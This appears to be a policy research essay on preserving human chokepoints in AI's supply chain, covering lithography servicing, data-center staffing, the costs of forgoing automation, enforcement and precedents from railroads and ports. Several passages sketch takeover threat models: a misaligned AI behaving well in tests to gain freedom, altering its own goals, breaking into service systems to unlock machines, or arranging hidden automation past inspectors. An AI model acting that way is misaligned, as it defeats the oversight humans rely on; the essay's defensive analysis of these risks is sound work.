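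ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, has used this experience to argue against a complete servicing ban. He said that if ASML left, somebody else would immediately start servicing its machines under another brand, and that factories with other toolmakers' abandoned equipment are still running (王, 2026, *光刻机巨头：就算我们切断维护服务，中国晶圆厂仍能正常运转*, a Chinese news report). Fouquet has a strong interest in avoiding a ban, because ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its sales this year (Zhang, 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*).

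*Lithography War* (2026), by @lithos_graphein, a pseudonymous engineer with 30 years in the field, argues that a ban would backfire in a different way. The machines constantly produce data that ASML uses to improve them, and even the factories cannot see it. If ASML left, a Chinese toolmaker could take over the service work, get at the data and learn to build its own machines. On this view, a manufacturer also protects its knowledge by servicing its machines.

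The Chinese case shows that skilled people can replace a manufacturer's engineers. It provides little evidence about whether factories can run without people, because every workaround relied on them. It also didn't involve a complete withdrawal of service, or any withdrawal from an EUV factory, since ASML has not been allowed to sell EUV machines to China. Nobody has published how often the Chinese machines stood idle, so output might have grown faster with full service.

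A harder test may come from the MATCH Act, which senators have attached to the annual defense bill. It would ban sales to China of all immersion scanners, which print through a thin layer of water and are the best lithography machines China can still buy. The Senate version would also end servicing of the roughly 350 already there, cutting off ASML's parts, software and engineers of every nationality. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the sales at risk at up to $9 billion. By late November 2026 the bill was not yet law, and the Dutch trade minister had told parliament that his government opposed its reach over companies outside the US (Ma, 2026, *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*).

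### What data-center technicians do

Some data-center technicians replace failed servers, memory and drives, clean and reconnect optical cables, and install new racks. Others maintain the chillers, pumps, batteries and generators. The first group's mistakes usually affect a few machines, but a cooling failure can shut down a building.

Even the largest data centers need few technicians. Meta announced in 2025 that a data center in El Paso, Texas, which could grow to 1,000 megawatts, would support about 100 permanent jobs. It promised at least 500 for a site of more than 2,000 megawatts in Louisiana. That is roughly one job per 10 megawatts in El Paso and one per 4 megawatts in Louisiana, including jobs that don't involve working on servers. The proportional staffing rule considered earlier, with one technician always on duty for every 10 megawatts, would require about one employee per 2 megawatts.

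One night in August 2023, a dip in the grid's voltage knocked out cooling units at a Microsoft data center in Sydney. Staff had to restart the chillers by hand, and Microsoft's own review concluded that the three people on site were too few to do it in time. The building heated up, and the company had to turn some equipment off. Microsoft then temporarily raised the night team from three people to seven, and also began improving the automation.

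A software error can block the remote access needed to fix it. In October 2021 a faulty command disconnected Facebook's data centers from the internet and from each other. Engineers could not log in remotely, so the company sent people to the buildings. Facebook later explained that they needed extra time because its sites are hard to enter and its equipment is hard to modify even from inside. The outage lasted about six hours. If an AI made a similar mistake and there were no people left to send, it could lose its network permanently.

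Ordinary breakdowns are a slower threat. Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes 54 days of training an AI model on 16,384 chips. The job stopped unexpectedly 419 times, and Meta traced about 78% of these interruptions, or about six a day, to hardware. Software handled all but three of the interruptions without significant human intervention. It can restart the job without the faulty machine, but it cannot repair broken parts.

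Suppose one in five of those hardware faults disabled an eight-chip server until a technician replaced a part. With no technicians, the cluster would lose about a fifth of its servers in the first year, and half of them in a little over three years. The real decline might be much faster, because a failed chiller or network switch could disable many servers at once. But an AI that could run on less computing power would not need a technician every day to survive.

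Operators could design data centers to run longer without technicians. In 2018 Microsoft sank a sealed container of servers off Scotland's Orkney islands for two years. Six of its 855 servers failed, compared with eight of 135 in a matching group on land. Microsoft suspected that the nitrogen inside the container and the absence of people bumping into things both helped. It has since ended the project, and AI servers run hotter than those did and become outdated quickly. Still, the result suggests that much of a technician's work exists because companies find it cheaper to send someone than to build equipment that lasts.

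Robots have taken over little of this work so far. Meta and Microsoft are testing robots that mostly handle cables and servers, which would not have solved the problem in Sydney, where someone was needed at the chillers. But robots may not need human dexterity if the equipment is redesigned to suit them. Tape libraries have used simple robotic arms for decades because every cartridge has the same shape and sits in a known slot. A manufacturer that gave AI chips and cables similarly standard shapes and fixed positions could automate most replacements without humanoid robots.

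### Making a commercial chokepoint deliberate

The companies involved want to rely less on technician visits. A stopped lithography machine can cost its owner thousands of euros a minute, and ASML sells reliability as well as repairs. Its engineers already use AI diagnostics to plan preventive maintenance, according to ASML's *Financial performance*. Fewer visits also save data-center operators money on wages, though avoiding outages is probably worth more to them. Without intervention, these companies will keep reducing the dependence on technicians that a safety policy would be meant to preserve.

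The Dutch government may be best placed to stop them. ASML needs a license to export its most advanced machines outside the EU, and no other company sells EUV machines. The government could license exports on the condition that ASML's human engineers keep doing certain calibrations and repairs, and attach the same condition to spare parts for machines already in use. Factories inside the EU, such as Intel's in Ireland, would need a separate rule. The US also has some leverage, because ASML builds its EUV light sources in California.

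ASML would then have to enforce the condition. A software lock that opens for an authorized engineer would be easiest, but an AI that broke into the service system could open it too. A physical key would be better, if the machine could not finish calibrating without it and ASML kept the keys away from the factory. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML could remotely disable its machines in Taiwan if China invaded. But a machine with a remote switch like that keeps running unless someone uses the switch, and the switch requires a connection that hostile software could use.

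Rules to keep engineers' repair knowledge from AI would be harder to enforce. A government could forbid ASML to train AI on its repair records, but engineers would object to losing a tool that helps them, and inspectors would struggle to tell software that searches the records from software that could do the repairs alone. Mirrors and other precision parts are easier to count. Reserving some steps of their manufacture for people would also keep chip production dependent on humans if the engineers' knowledge leaked.

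A city or utility could require a minimum number of technicians before approving a data center or its electricity supply, as the NRC does for reactor operators. But reserving repairs for them would provide little protection if the hardware rarely broke, and no regulator would want to forbid reliable servers. The reserved task would have to be one that is needed however reliable the equipment is. One possibility is replacing the cooling system's filters every month, provided that the servers shut down if nobody did it.

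## What it costs to forgo automation

Paying someone to change a data center's filters every month would cost its owner almost nothing. Keeping people in jobs across AI's whole supply chain would cost more. Companies would keep paying wages that machines could save them, and they would grow more slowly if they couldn't train people as fast as machines could build new capacity. The wage cost is fairly small today and can be estimated. The lost growth is close to zero while people still do the work better than robots, but it could become enormous once they don't.

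### The wage bill today

A 1,000-megawatt reactor needs about 600 permanent staff and contractors, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Measuring Employment Generated by the Nuclear Power Sector*. The U.S. Department of Energy gives median salaries of $104,240 for nuclear technicians and $122,610 for reactor operators. If the average worker costs $150,000 with benefits, staffing costs $90 million a year. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Nuclear Costs in Context* (2025) puts the average cost of generating nuclear power at $31.76 per megawatt-hour, or about $254 million for the 8 million megawatt-hours that such a reactor produces in a year. Staffing is therefore about 35% of the generating cost. The Institute's figure excludes construction, so the share would be lower at a new plant still paying that off.

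Chip factories spend a smaller share of their budgets on staff. In 2024 TSMC planned to spend $65 billion on three Arizona factories with about 6,000 jobs. At $150,000 per person, each factory would pay its staff $300 million a year. With the construction cost spread over seven years, staff would account for about 9% of annual staff and construction costs combined, and less once chemicals and electricity were included.

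Labor accounts for a tiny share of a data center's costs. Meta's plans for Texas and Louisiana work out to 100–250 jobs per 1,000 megawatts. A data center of that size costs very roughly $50 billion including chips, or $10 billion a year if the owner replaces everything after five years.

| Site | Staff | Pay and benefits per year | Annual cost for comparison | Staff share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
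| 1,000-megawatt reactor | 600 | $90 million | $254 million | 35% |
| Advanced chip factory | 2,000 | $300 million | $3.4 billion | 9% |
| 1,000-megawatt data center | 100–250 | $15–38 million | $10 billion | Under 0.5% |

The estimates for the chip factory and the data center are rougher than the one for the reactor, but even if they are off by a factor of two, a data center could employ several times as many technicians without much effect on its costs. A reactor could not do the same, but a rule need not reserve every job there for people. The licensed operators whom American law already requires add about 44 cents per megawatt-hour at a large reactor, or 1.4% of the generating cost.

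Staff numbers also vary for reasons unrelated to robots. A study for a South Korean union found that each of the country's nuclear plants employs about half as many people as a plant elsewhere, according to Asia Business Daily's *Wages of Korean Nuclear Power Workers at 70% of Major Countries*. The union had an interest in showing that its members were overstretched. But if the figure is right, a law that froze American staffing levels would preserve some jobs that plants can already run without.

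Wages are the most that automation could save, because machines cost money too, though they may not cost much. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of labor that costs $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. The calculation leaves out repairs, which Lee expects to be a major expense. If the robot replaced only one person's 40-hour week, it would pay for itself in about 25 weeks. In either case, an owner would want the robot even if wages were a tiny part of the budget.

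Cotra's guess of tens of millions of workers for the whole supply chain allows a rough estimate of the total cost. At $50,000 each, ten million workers would cost $500 billion a year, a little under half a percent of world output, and thirty million would cost over 1%. That money goes to the workers, so society loses only what they would have produced in other jobs, which is very little if they would otherwise be unemployed.

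### When trained staff set the pace

In the simplest model of a bottleneck, output is the smaller of what the machines could produce and what the available staff can support.

output = min(M, S ÷ r)

M is the machines' capacity, S is the number of trained staff, and r is the number of staff the law requires per unit of capacity. The staff can legally run at most S ÷ r units of capacity, so once M exceeds that limit, adding machines does not increase output.

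Suppose an industry starts with exactly enough staff. Its machines could double every year, but the number of trained people grows by 10%.

| Years | Output without the rule | Output with the rule | Output lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| 1 | 2 | 1.1 | 45% |
| 3 | 8 | 1.33 | 83% |
| 5 | 32 | 1.61 | 95% |

These losses dwarf the wage bill. After five years the industry could have grown 32-fold, and instead it has grown by about 60%.

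Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, expects a fully automated economy to double about once a year. He used the US government's 2017 tables of what 402 industries buy from each other to estimate how fast those industries could expand if they also produced their own robot workers. Construction delays would lengthen the doubling time, but it would stay well under two years. An economy that reinvested only half its output would double every 20 months.

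Growth would be slower in the early years, because today's economy makes few robots and few of the machine tools needed to build more. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double, and two more to double again. If power limited the number of data centers, their capacity would grow fourfold in six years. Staff growing at 10% a year would allow only a 1.8-fold increase, so the rule would reduce output by a little over half. That is still a large loss, but far less than the 97% implied by six years of yearly doubling.

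Training faster would also help. *The Nuclear Workforce*, a report from the National Center for Energy Analytics, projects that the number of American reactor operators and technicians will grow relatively slowly because licensing takes 18–24 months. Shorter courses could suit simpler jobs. If the number of trained staff grew by 50% a year instead of 10%, output in the example would rise 7.6-fold in five years.

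Automation elsewhere could supply the recruits. Binder points out that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before running short of workers. At one doubling a year, that would take a little over four years. But people such as former accountants would have to be able and willing to retrain quickly as lineworkers.

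A legislature could also let each technician look after 20% more equipment every year. If staff also grew by 10% a year, output could quadruple in five years. By then each person would be responsible for two and a half times as much equipment, so AI would depend on fewer people relative to its size. Most ways of reducing the rule's economic cost have this drawback, though faster training is the main exception.

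The rule would cost nothing, though, if something else limited output more. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the real limit on growth will be the cost of having people verify AI's work. If verification kept an industry's growth to 5% a year, a staffing rule that allowed 10% would make no difference.

### How far machines can stand in for people

The bottleneck model assumes that extra machines cannot make up for missing staff at all. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma). At zero, the two have to be used in fixed proportions. If machines and staff start out equally important, output is

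Y = (½Mᵖ + ½Sᵖ)^(1/p), where p = (σ − 1)/σ

Here S is measured relative to its starting level, like M. In the five-year example, M is 32 and S is 1.61.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output after five years |
|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1.6 |
| 0.3 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 3.1 |
| 1 | 7.2 |
| Perfect substitutes | 16.8 |

A law that fixes the number of technicians per megawatt sets the elasticity of substitution between technicians and machines to zero at each site. But because chips and AI models keep getting more efficient, the law could severely limit electricity use while only slightly limiting AI's abilities. Slower construction would then cost the economy less and do less to limit what a misaligned AI could do.

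*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models an economy in which the tasks that machines do badly, called weak links, limit how much the other tasks can add to output. It uses an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3. In the model, making machines infinitely productive at all the thinking work people now do, about a third of the economy, would raise output by less than a fifth, because productivity in the other two-thirds would not change.

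Jones and Tonetti also asked what would have happened if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving the machines they already used. At least 87% of the growth in productivity between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared. This is the closest thing to a historical estimate of the cost of forgoing automation, but it is shaky. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to judge which tasks machines did in each period, a step they call "heroic". With an elasticity of 0.1 instead of 0.3, the loss falls to 57%. They report no estimate for the case in which automation proceeded half as fast as ChatGPT judged. A freeze on all new automation is also far broader than any human chokepoint.

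Jones and Tonetti's simulations of the future are more relevant, because one version keeps 3% of tasks human forever. If machines improve at the pace typical of American business, this makes no visible difference for about 75 years. Income per person in 2060 is 13% above its earlier trend with or without the 3%. If every machine improves as fast as computers have, income without the 3% becomes infinite before 2060, which means the model no longer describes anything possible. Keeping 3% of tasks human eventually slows growth to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, assumed to be 0.5% a year.

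The cost of reserving a few tasks for humans as a chokepoint therefore depends heavily on how fast robots improve. It would be low on Lee's forecast but could be extremely high on Cotra's.

Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, looks at what happens to the people who do the remaining work. He starts from a model by the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo in which computers eventually do every essential task, and workers' share of income falls toward zero. Bara adds physical tasks that machines can do only with vastly more computing power, or not at all. If physical work has a weight of β (beta) in production and stays human, growth is

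(1 − β) × growth in computing power + β × (growth in labor + growth in labor's productivity)

If β is one half, computing power grows by 20% a year, and labor and its productivity stay constant, the economy grows by 10% a year and workers keep half of all income.

In Bara's numerical example, people keep this physical work for about 92 years, but that figure is unreliable. He estimates the world's AI computing capacity at 10²² operations per second, then uses the same number as the total for a year, which has over 30 million seconds. Correcting this error alone would cut the 92 years to about six. He also assumes a workforce of only 500,000, and a larger one would take longer to replace.

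The argument about income applies at any date. When trained staff limit growth, companies compete for them and bid up their pay. Data center technicians now account for under 0.5% of a large site's annual spending, but under a binding rule their share could grow to many times that, so today's wages are a poor guide to what the rule would cost companies later.

### RAND's comparison of tools and agents

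The most direct attempt to estimate the economic cost of limiting AI is *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma 2025), from the American research organization RAND. It simulates two economies from 2025 to 2045. In one, AI is only a tool that makes people more productive. In the other, AI agents do jobs and research on their own, and companies can add agents by buying more computing power. Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with different input values because many of the inputs are guesses.

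| | AI as a tool | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Average growth per year | 2.0% | 5.8% |
| Median growth per year | 2.0% | 4.6% |
| Average size in 2045, compared with the tool economy | 1 | 3.55 |

The report describes the agent economy as ending up nearly four times larger, which doesn't seem to match the average gap of 3.8 percentage points a year. Over 20 years, an economy growing by 5.8% a year reaches about 3.1 times its starting size, and one growing by 2.0% reaches about 1.5 times, a ratio of only 2.1.

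The larger number is an average of the final ratios, and it is raised by a few extreme runs, some of which ended with the agent economy several orders of magnitude larger than the tool economy. A single run with a ratio of 1,000 would add about one point to the average of 1,000 runs. The median growth rates better represent a typical run, and they compound to an agent economy about 1.65 times larger. In about 2% of runs, the tool economy ended slightly larger.

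Sytsma also calculated that the safety of the tool economy would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times a year's GDP to make up for its lower output through 2045, depending on how much society dislikes risk. If the difference in growth continued after 2045, the range would rise to 2.4 to 7.7 times. He considers the figures for 2045 a fairly low bar, given that the danger includes human extinction.

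A human chokepoint differs from his tool economy in several ways, some of which would make it cost less and others more. The tool economy bars AI from doing any job independently, including research, which is where much of the agent economy's extra growth comes from. A chokepoint would reserve only certain physical tasks for humans and let AI write software and design drugs, so on this count it should cost less.

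However, the number of AI agents in the model depends on the stock of computing hardware. Two of the inputs that best explained the difference in growth were how much society invests in hardware and how many agents each unit of hardware can run. A rule that slowed the building of chip factories and data centers would limit the hardware directly. Better software could partly offset this by running more agents on the same chips.

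The simulation also assumes that AI is already safe and that economies adjust to it without disruption, so a chokepoint has no safety benefit in it. And 5.8% growth is far slower than Binder's yearly doubling, so Sytsma's result can't serve as an upper limit on the cost of reserving physical work. It is probably too high if robots spread slowly, and much too low if they can soon build more of themselves.

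### Safety at work, medicine, jobs and blackouts

GDP leaves out some of what people would lose. Mining and power-line repair are dangerous, and robots could take over the riskiest tasks. Suppose the reserved jobs killed 10 in every 100,000 workers a year, about three times the American average. In a workforce of ten million, that would be 1,000 deaths a year. A chokepoint could cause fewer deaths if it reserved safer steps for people, such as closing a breaker from behind a barrier, and left the climbing to machines.

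People also make mistakes and damage equipment, which may partly explain why servers failed less often in Microsoft's sealed undersea container than on land.

Slower growth in computing could delay medical progress, but probably by less than the figures for output suggest. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes drug development as already held back by slow experiments, since human trials take time however clever their designers are. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that, with no increase in laboratories or lab workers, making technology advance ten times faster would take about 3.7 times as much thinking as it would if physical work didn't matter. They expect AI to supply far more than that. If so, a rule about chip factories might delay a new drug only a little, while a general ban on dexterous robots might delay it more, because it would also keep robots out of laboratories.

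If a treatment would save a million lives a year, a six-month delay would mean 500,000 more deaths. Delay would also hold back clean energy. Binder expects an automated economy that replaced fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants to double in size in closer to two years than one. Reserving power plant construction for people would make that replacement slower. The law could exempt clean power, but this would weaken one of the more important chokepoints.

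Supporters often mention jobs as a benefit. The reader of Understanding AI who proposed banning dexterous robots thought that physical work would also make people's lives more fulfilling, though some miners might not find their work fulfilling. If preserving incomes were the only aim, it would be simpler to let machines do the work and share the proceeds, as *AI 2040* does with its dividend.

But work gives people political power as well as income. Binder argues that governments have had to listen to citizens partly because they needed taxpayers and soldiers. Rulers who live on oil money often ignore their people, and full automation could put every government in that position. A dividend does not solve this, because a government that doesn't need its citizens can stop paying it. Keeping millions of people necessary might help, but reserving a few hundred jobs at chip factories would mostly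 give power to those workers.

A trained workforce is also useful in ordinary emergencies, as it was in Ukraine. Investigators estimated that the 2003 blackout cost the United States $4–10 billion. An extra 1,000 field staff at $150,000 each would cost $150 million a year, and would break even if they prevented one $6 billion blackout every 40 years.

But requiring human staff can also cause outages. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, observes that damage to a single weak link can be very costly when everything else depends on it. Keeping humans indispensable deliberately creates such a link. If hospitals and water companies come to rely on AI, an epidemic among data center technicians could interrupt their services. Employing spare technicians at many sites would reduce this danger but raise the wage bill.

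### Whether alignment would be cheaper

The critic who preferred alignment to Lee's rule expected alignment to be cheaper in the long run. He compared it to teaching a dog to fetch, where the owner gets the dog to understand what he wants instead of controlling its every movement.

On cost alone, he is probably right. Developers could apply a method for aligning AI to every later system, while a chokepoint needs workers every year and costs more as the economy grows. Ten thousand alignment researchers with a budget of $1 million each would need $10 billion a year. That is roughly a fiftieth of the wages of ten million supply chain workers, and spending it would not slow economic growth.

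Nobody knows whether the research will succeed, or how to be sure that it has. A misaligned AI could behave well in tests because it expected to have more freedom afterwards. Another reader of Understanding AI made the related point that limits don't count as limits if an AI can change them. An AI that gains access to its own software might alter the goals its developers gave it, but it can't use software to remove its need for someone to splice a cable.

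Seen this way, a chokepoint is insurance in case alignment fails. It is worth buying if

reduction in the chance of a takeover × loss from a takeover > cost of the rule

Suppose a takeover would cost humanity the equivalent of 20 years of present output, which is a low estimate if it kills everyone. A narrow rule that cost 0.5% of output a year for 20 years would add up to a tenth of a year's output, ignoring interest. To break even, it would have to lower the chance of a takeover by only half a percentage point. A restriction as costly as Sytsma's tool economy, at 1.2–2.8 years of output, would have to lower it by 6–14 points.

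If there is a 10% chance that alignment fails unnoticed and leads to a takeover, and a chokepoint would prevent half of those takeovers, then the chokepoint lowers the risk by 5 percentage points. That easily justifies the narrow rule but not quite the broad one. Someone who puts more value on human survival, or is more pessimistic about alignment, could reasonably want both. Neither rule is worth adopting for someone who doubts that a chokepoint would prevent any takeovers.

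Governments can also pay for both alignment research and a chokepoint, since technicians' wages don't come out of the research budget. A chokepoint that slowed the growth of AI might even help by giving researchers more time, though they would have less computing power for experiments. Sytsma's simulation suggests what a year of that time is worth. In the median run, the gain from AI agents becoming able to multiply themselves a year sooner was about 60% of a year's GDP, again assuming that the agents are safe.

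As machines improve, the rule forgoes more output, so it becomes more expensive just when people are most likely to need its protection. A government that planned to drop the rule once it became too expensive might do so just as AI was about to become able to operate without people. It could avoid this by keeping the rule until there was enough evidence that alignment had worked, provided it could judge that evidence and was willing to bear the cost until then.

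## Whether firms and states would keep to the rules

A single company or country can gain by breaking a rule even when the rule benefits everyone overall. A company that automated while its rivals kept paying technicians would save money and grow faster, and the rest of the world would share the extra danger.

### Why each side is tempted

Suppose two rival companies or countries each earn 10 units a year while both keep people in the reserved jobs. A side that automates alone gains 8, including 3 taken from its rival. If both automate, each gains 5 and takes nothing from the other. But each decision to automate also raises the risk of an AI takeover, and that added risk lowers each side's payoff by 4.

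| | B keeps people | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps people | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 3, B earns 14 |
| A automates | A earns 14, B earns 3 | A earns 7, B earns 7 |

Whatever B does, A earns 4 more by automating, and the same is true for B. So both automate and end up with 7, although they would have had 10 if neither had automated.

The result depends on how much danger each side sees. If both put the harm from each decision to automate below 2.5, they would prefer a world in which everyone automates and see no need for a rule. If they put it above 8, neither would automate even without a rule. Only between those values is a rule both useful and tempting to break. Two countries could disagree about the danger. A government that shared Lee's doubts about superintelligence would put the harm near zero and see a rival's warnings as an attempt to slow it down.

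An enforcer can change the payoffs by punishing whoever automates. Complying is the better choice if

chance of detection × penalty > gain from cheating

The gain in the table is 4, so if inspectors catch half of all cheats, the penalty has to exceed 8.

The gain from breaking the rules grows as AI improves. For example, a company might have to employ 1,000 technicians at $150,000 each and face a 25% chance that inspectors would catch it if it replaced them.

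| Stage | Gain from cheating for a year | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|
| Robots cost almost as much as staff | $15 million | $60 million |
| Robots cost very little | $150 million | $600 million |
| A shortage of staff is holding back the company's growth | $5 billion | $20 billion |

The NRC's maximum fine, charged every day for a year, comes to about $136 million. That would be enough only at the earliest stage.

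A regulator could threaten to close the company for good, but even that has a limit. If the company discounts future profits at a rate d, and inspectors have a chance p of catching it each year, cheating still pays when it multiplies annual profit by more than

1 + p/d

With a 25% chance of detection and a 10% discount rate, the threshold is 3.5. In the earlier example, where machines double every year and trained staff grow by 10%, cheating would pass it early in the third year. Raising the chance of detection to 90% would lift the threshold to 10 but delay this by less than two years.

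This calculation is too pessimistic about large-scale cheating. A data center six times larger than its staff could legally support would show up in its electricity use, so the more a firm gained by cheating, the more likely it would be to get caught. It is more worrying that a company might keep its output and payroll unchanged while installing machines that could take over the work. It would make little money from this at first, but the site would no longer need people. A fine would not deter a misaligned AI from arranging the installation, so inspectors would have to find the machines.

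### What an inspector could see

| Claim to check | Method | Difficulty | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manual switch works | Throw it on a random day and watch the breakers open | Easy | Someone tampers with it after the visit |
| The required staff are on site | Compare the people on shift with the payroll and licenses | Easy | They are present, but the site doesn't need them |
| The owner has no more robots than allowed | Count them at factories, ports and work sites | Hard | Some machines fall outside the definition |
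| No hidden automation exists | Search the site, its software and its suppliers | Nearly impossible | The robots are elsewhere, or their abilities are switched off |

Inspectors don't have to visit every site. Suppose a company has 500 sites and cheats at five of them. If inspectors visit 50 at random each year and always recognize cheating, they have a 41% chance of finding at least one of the five. If they recognize it only half the time, the chance falls to about 23%. Random inspections may be enough to deter a company from leaving out a night shift, but they would only weakly deter hidden automation, which inspectors would usually fail to recognize.

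Inspectors could check whether a site depends on its staff by sending them home for a month and seeing whether output falls. But a dishonest owner could hide machines that do the staff's work, leave them off during the test and turn them on after the inspectors had gone. A fall in output therefore wouldn't prove that the site needs people, though steady output would prove that it can run without them.

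Robots are hard to count because records are poor. CSET's *RFI Response Section 232 National Security Investigation of Imports of Robotics*, a submission to a US trade inquiry from a Georgetown University research center, points out that most sales are between businesses, which see no need to publish how many robots they use or what parts are in them. A government could require businesses to report this information, or it could count a part that is harder to make, such as the precision gears that currently limit humanoid robot production. But other machines also use those gears, and designers would look for ways to build joints without them.

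Workers see more than visiting inspectors do, and they have a good reason to report machines that could replace them. A law could also reward them for reporting. But relying on workers would be less effective once they had little to do, because a technician with a well-paid job at a site that secretly ran itself might prefer not to report it.

### Trains: a rule that survived two presidents

Laws and contracts already keep people in particular jobs, and disputes over them give some idea of how long such rules last. The American rule on train crews is one of the more durable. Freight railroads have wanted one-person crews, while unions have wanted two people on each train.

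The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) proposed a minimum of two crew members per train in 2016. Under President Trump, it withdrew the proposal in 2019 and tried to override state laws that required two people. A federal appeals court overturned the 2019 decision in 2021. FreightWaves' *US Circuit Court rejects FRA's actions on train crew size* reports that the court objected that the agency had moved from a minimum of two people to a maximum of one without following its usual procedures or fully explaining why.

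After a train carrying toxic chemicals derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, in 2023, unions again pressed for a rule requiring two-person train crews, according to Reuters. The train had three people on board, so the accident was weak evidence that requiring two would make trains safer, but it put railroad safety in the news. The Federal Railroad Administration issued the rule in 2024.

Six railroads and two industry associations sued over the rule. One opponent, the National Taxpayers Union, argues in *Eleventh Circuit Upholds “Full Crew” Railroad Regulation, 2-1* that one-person crews have operated safely and that Congress had declined to set a minimum crew size. The court upheld the rule on 11 August 2026. The second Trump administration had defended it, and BLET, the locomotive engineers' union, gave the administration full credit for doing so. The rule began under Democrats but gained the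 support of a Republican government that wanted to win union members' votes, or at least not lose them.

The Eleventh Circuit (2026), though, describes the rule as requiring two people unless one would be at least as safe. A railroad can apply for special approval, and the public can comment on the application, according to METRO Magazine. As automatic braking and monitoring improve, more applications should meet that test. As with reactor operators, a rule meant to keep humans indispensable would have to leave out this exception.

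Railroad work that passengers and voters rarely see has less protection. CSX plans to cut human track inspections after receiving a government waiver, according to *US railroad CSX plans to reduce human track inspections following government waiver* (2026). The World Socialist Web Site, which published the article, opposes the change and argues that automated inspection should supplement people instead. Legislators have also asked the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) not to rescind its certification requirements for dispatchers and signal workers, according to Progressive Railroading's *Legislators ask FRA not to rescind dispatch, signaling certification requirements*. Repairing power lines and chip machines is more like inspecting track than driving a train, because few voters would notice if machines took over.

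### Ports and trucks

Dockworkers on the East and Gulf Coasts rely on a contract instead of a law to limit automation. Their union, the International Longshoremen's Association, went on strike for three days in October 2024 over pay and automation. Donald Trump publicly backed the union that December, and members ratified a new contract in February 2025. The contract, which runs until the end of September 2030, keeps a ban on fully automated terminals and equipment but lets employers add some semi-automated machines on agreed terms.

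In June 2024 the union called off talks after learning, without any government inspector, of an apparent violation of the earlier contract. A terminal in Mobile, Alabama, was processing trucks through an automatic gate without using union members. The ban survives mainly because dockworkers can close ports from Maine to Texas, and shippers cannot easily move those ports. On the West Coast, where a different union accepted automation in its 2008 contract, several terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach have automated.

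Attempts to keep human drivers in autonomous trucks have done worse. In 2023 and again in 2024, California's legislature passed a bill, backed by the Teamsters union, that would have required a trained person in heavy autonomous trucks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both bills, arguing that state regulators already had the authority they needed. In 2025 those regulators proposed ending their ban on testing heavy trucks without drivers.

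The industry had gone to Texas, where no such ban applied. Aurora began driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston in May 2025. Within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the request of PACCAR, which built the trucks, though no law required one. A federal rule also requires warning triangles on the road behind a stopped truck, and a driverless truck has nobody on board to put them out. Regulators at first refused Aurora an exemption, then in October 2025 granted a temporary waiver that let it use flashing lights on the cab instead.

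The port rule lasted because dockworkers could shut down the ports, and the ports could not move. Data centers resemble trucks more than ports. They employ few people, most of whom have no union, and companies can build the next one in another state. Chip factories are harder to move, but the workers with the most power to stop them may be ASML's engineers, who have not tried to use that power to limit automation.

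Newer AI legislation shows how a requirement can be weakened before it takes effect. *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* (Khan, 2026) surveys American bills that keep people involved in AI decisions, many of them backed by unions and professional associations. Some of the weaker bills would let a company avoid telling the public it had used AI if a person had reviewed the output, so a quick glance could be enough. California's SB 1011 would give critical infrastructure workers "unimpeded authority" to override an AI. An earlier version also barred companies from using performance targets that may pressure workers into accepting the AI's recommendations. Without that ban, a worker might have the right to override the AI but be marked down for exercising it.

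Khan also describes an Illinois nursing bill that lists tasks AI may not perform, including assessing patients and deciding whom to admit. A law reserving repairs of power lines or chipmaking machines for humans could take the same form, but nurses are a much larger and more popular group than the people who service lithography machines.

### Dividing robots between the United States and China

No one can fine the United States or China the way a government can fine a company, so the robot cap in Plan A depends on both countries continuing to want it. They would first have to agree on what it covers.

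Robots are hard to define. The usual industrial definition requires a machine to be reprogrammable, able to do several kinds of work, and able to move along at least three axes. A humanoid meets it, but a single-purpose machine that swaps server parts might not, even if it replaced as many technicians. A broader definition could include dishwashers and self-driving cars. Each country would also want a definition that excluded the machines it made best.

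The countries would also have to divide the quota. In the scenario, the American cap in 2032 is 80 million robots. The table shows what China's cap would be if the two countries divided the quota in proportion to different measures.

| Basis for dividing the quota | United States | China | China's cap if America's is 80 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 340 million | 1.4 billion | 330 million |
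| Factory robots installed in 2024 | 34,000 | 295,000 | 690 million |
| Size of the economy in 2025 | $30 trillion | $19 trillion | 51 million |

China would start with a strong claim to a larger robot quota than America's, since its factories install more robots than the rest of the world combined, according to Semafor's *US robot makers push to counter China in a hold*. But an American president who agreed to let China have four or eight times as many robots as the United States would have trouble getting the treaty through the Senate. A Chinese leader would have similar trouble defending a quota smaller than America's.

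The cap on robots could also become a partisan issue in the US, with Democrats wanting a low one to protect jobs and Republicans a high one to increase growth. It could then change with each election, which would make it hard for China to trust. If many people lost their jobs before 2032, Congress might impose a cap on its own, and China would have little reason to match it. The countries could instead leave robots out of the original deal and negotiate over them a year or two later. There would be few robots to argue about at first, but the delay would give each country time to build up a stock it wanted to keep.

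Séb Krier, who works at Google DeepMind, called the plan in *AI 2040* politically naive and compared its caps to central planning. *AI 2040*'s reply, *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, argues that tradable permits let the market decide who gets the robots, and that China would want a deal because it would otherwise fall further behind. It also predicts less pressure to race after a deal, because both countries would have the means to slow down together. Permits settle who gets the robots within a country, but not how many each country gets.

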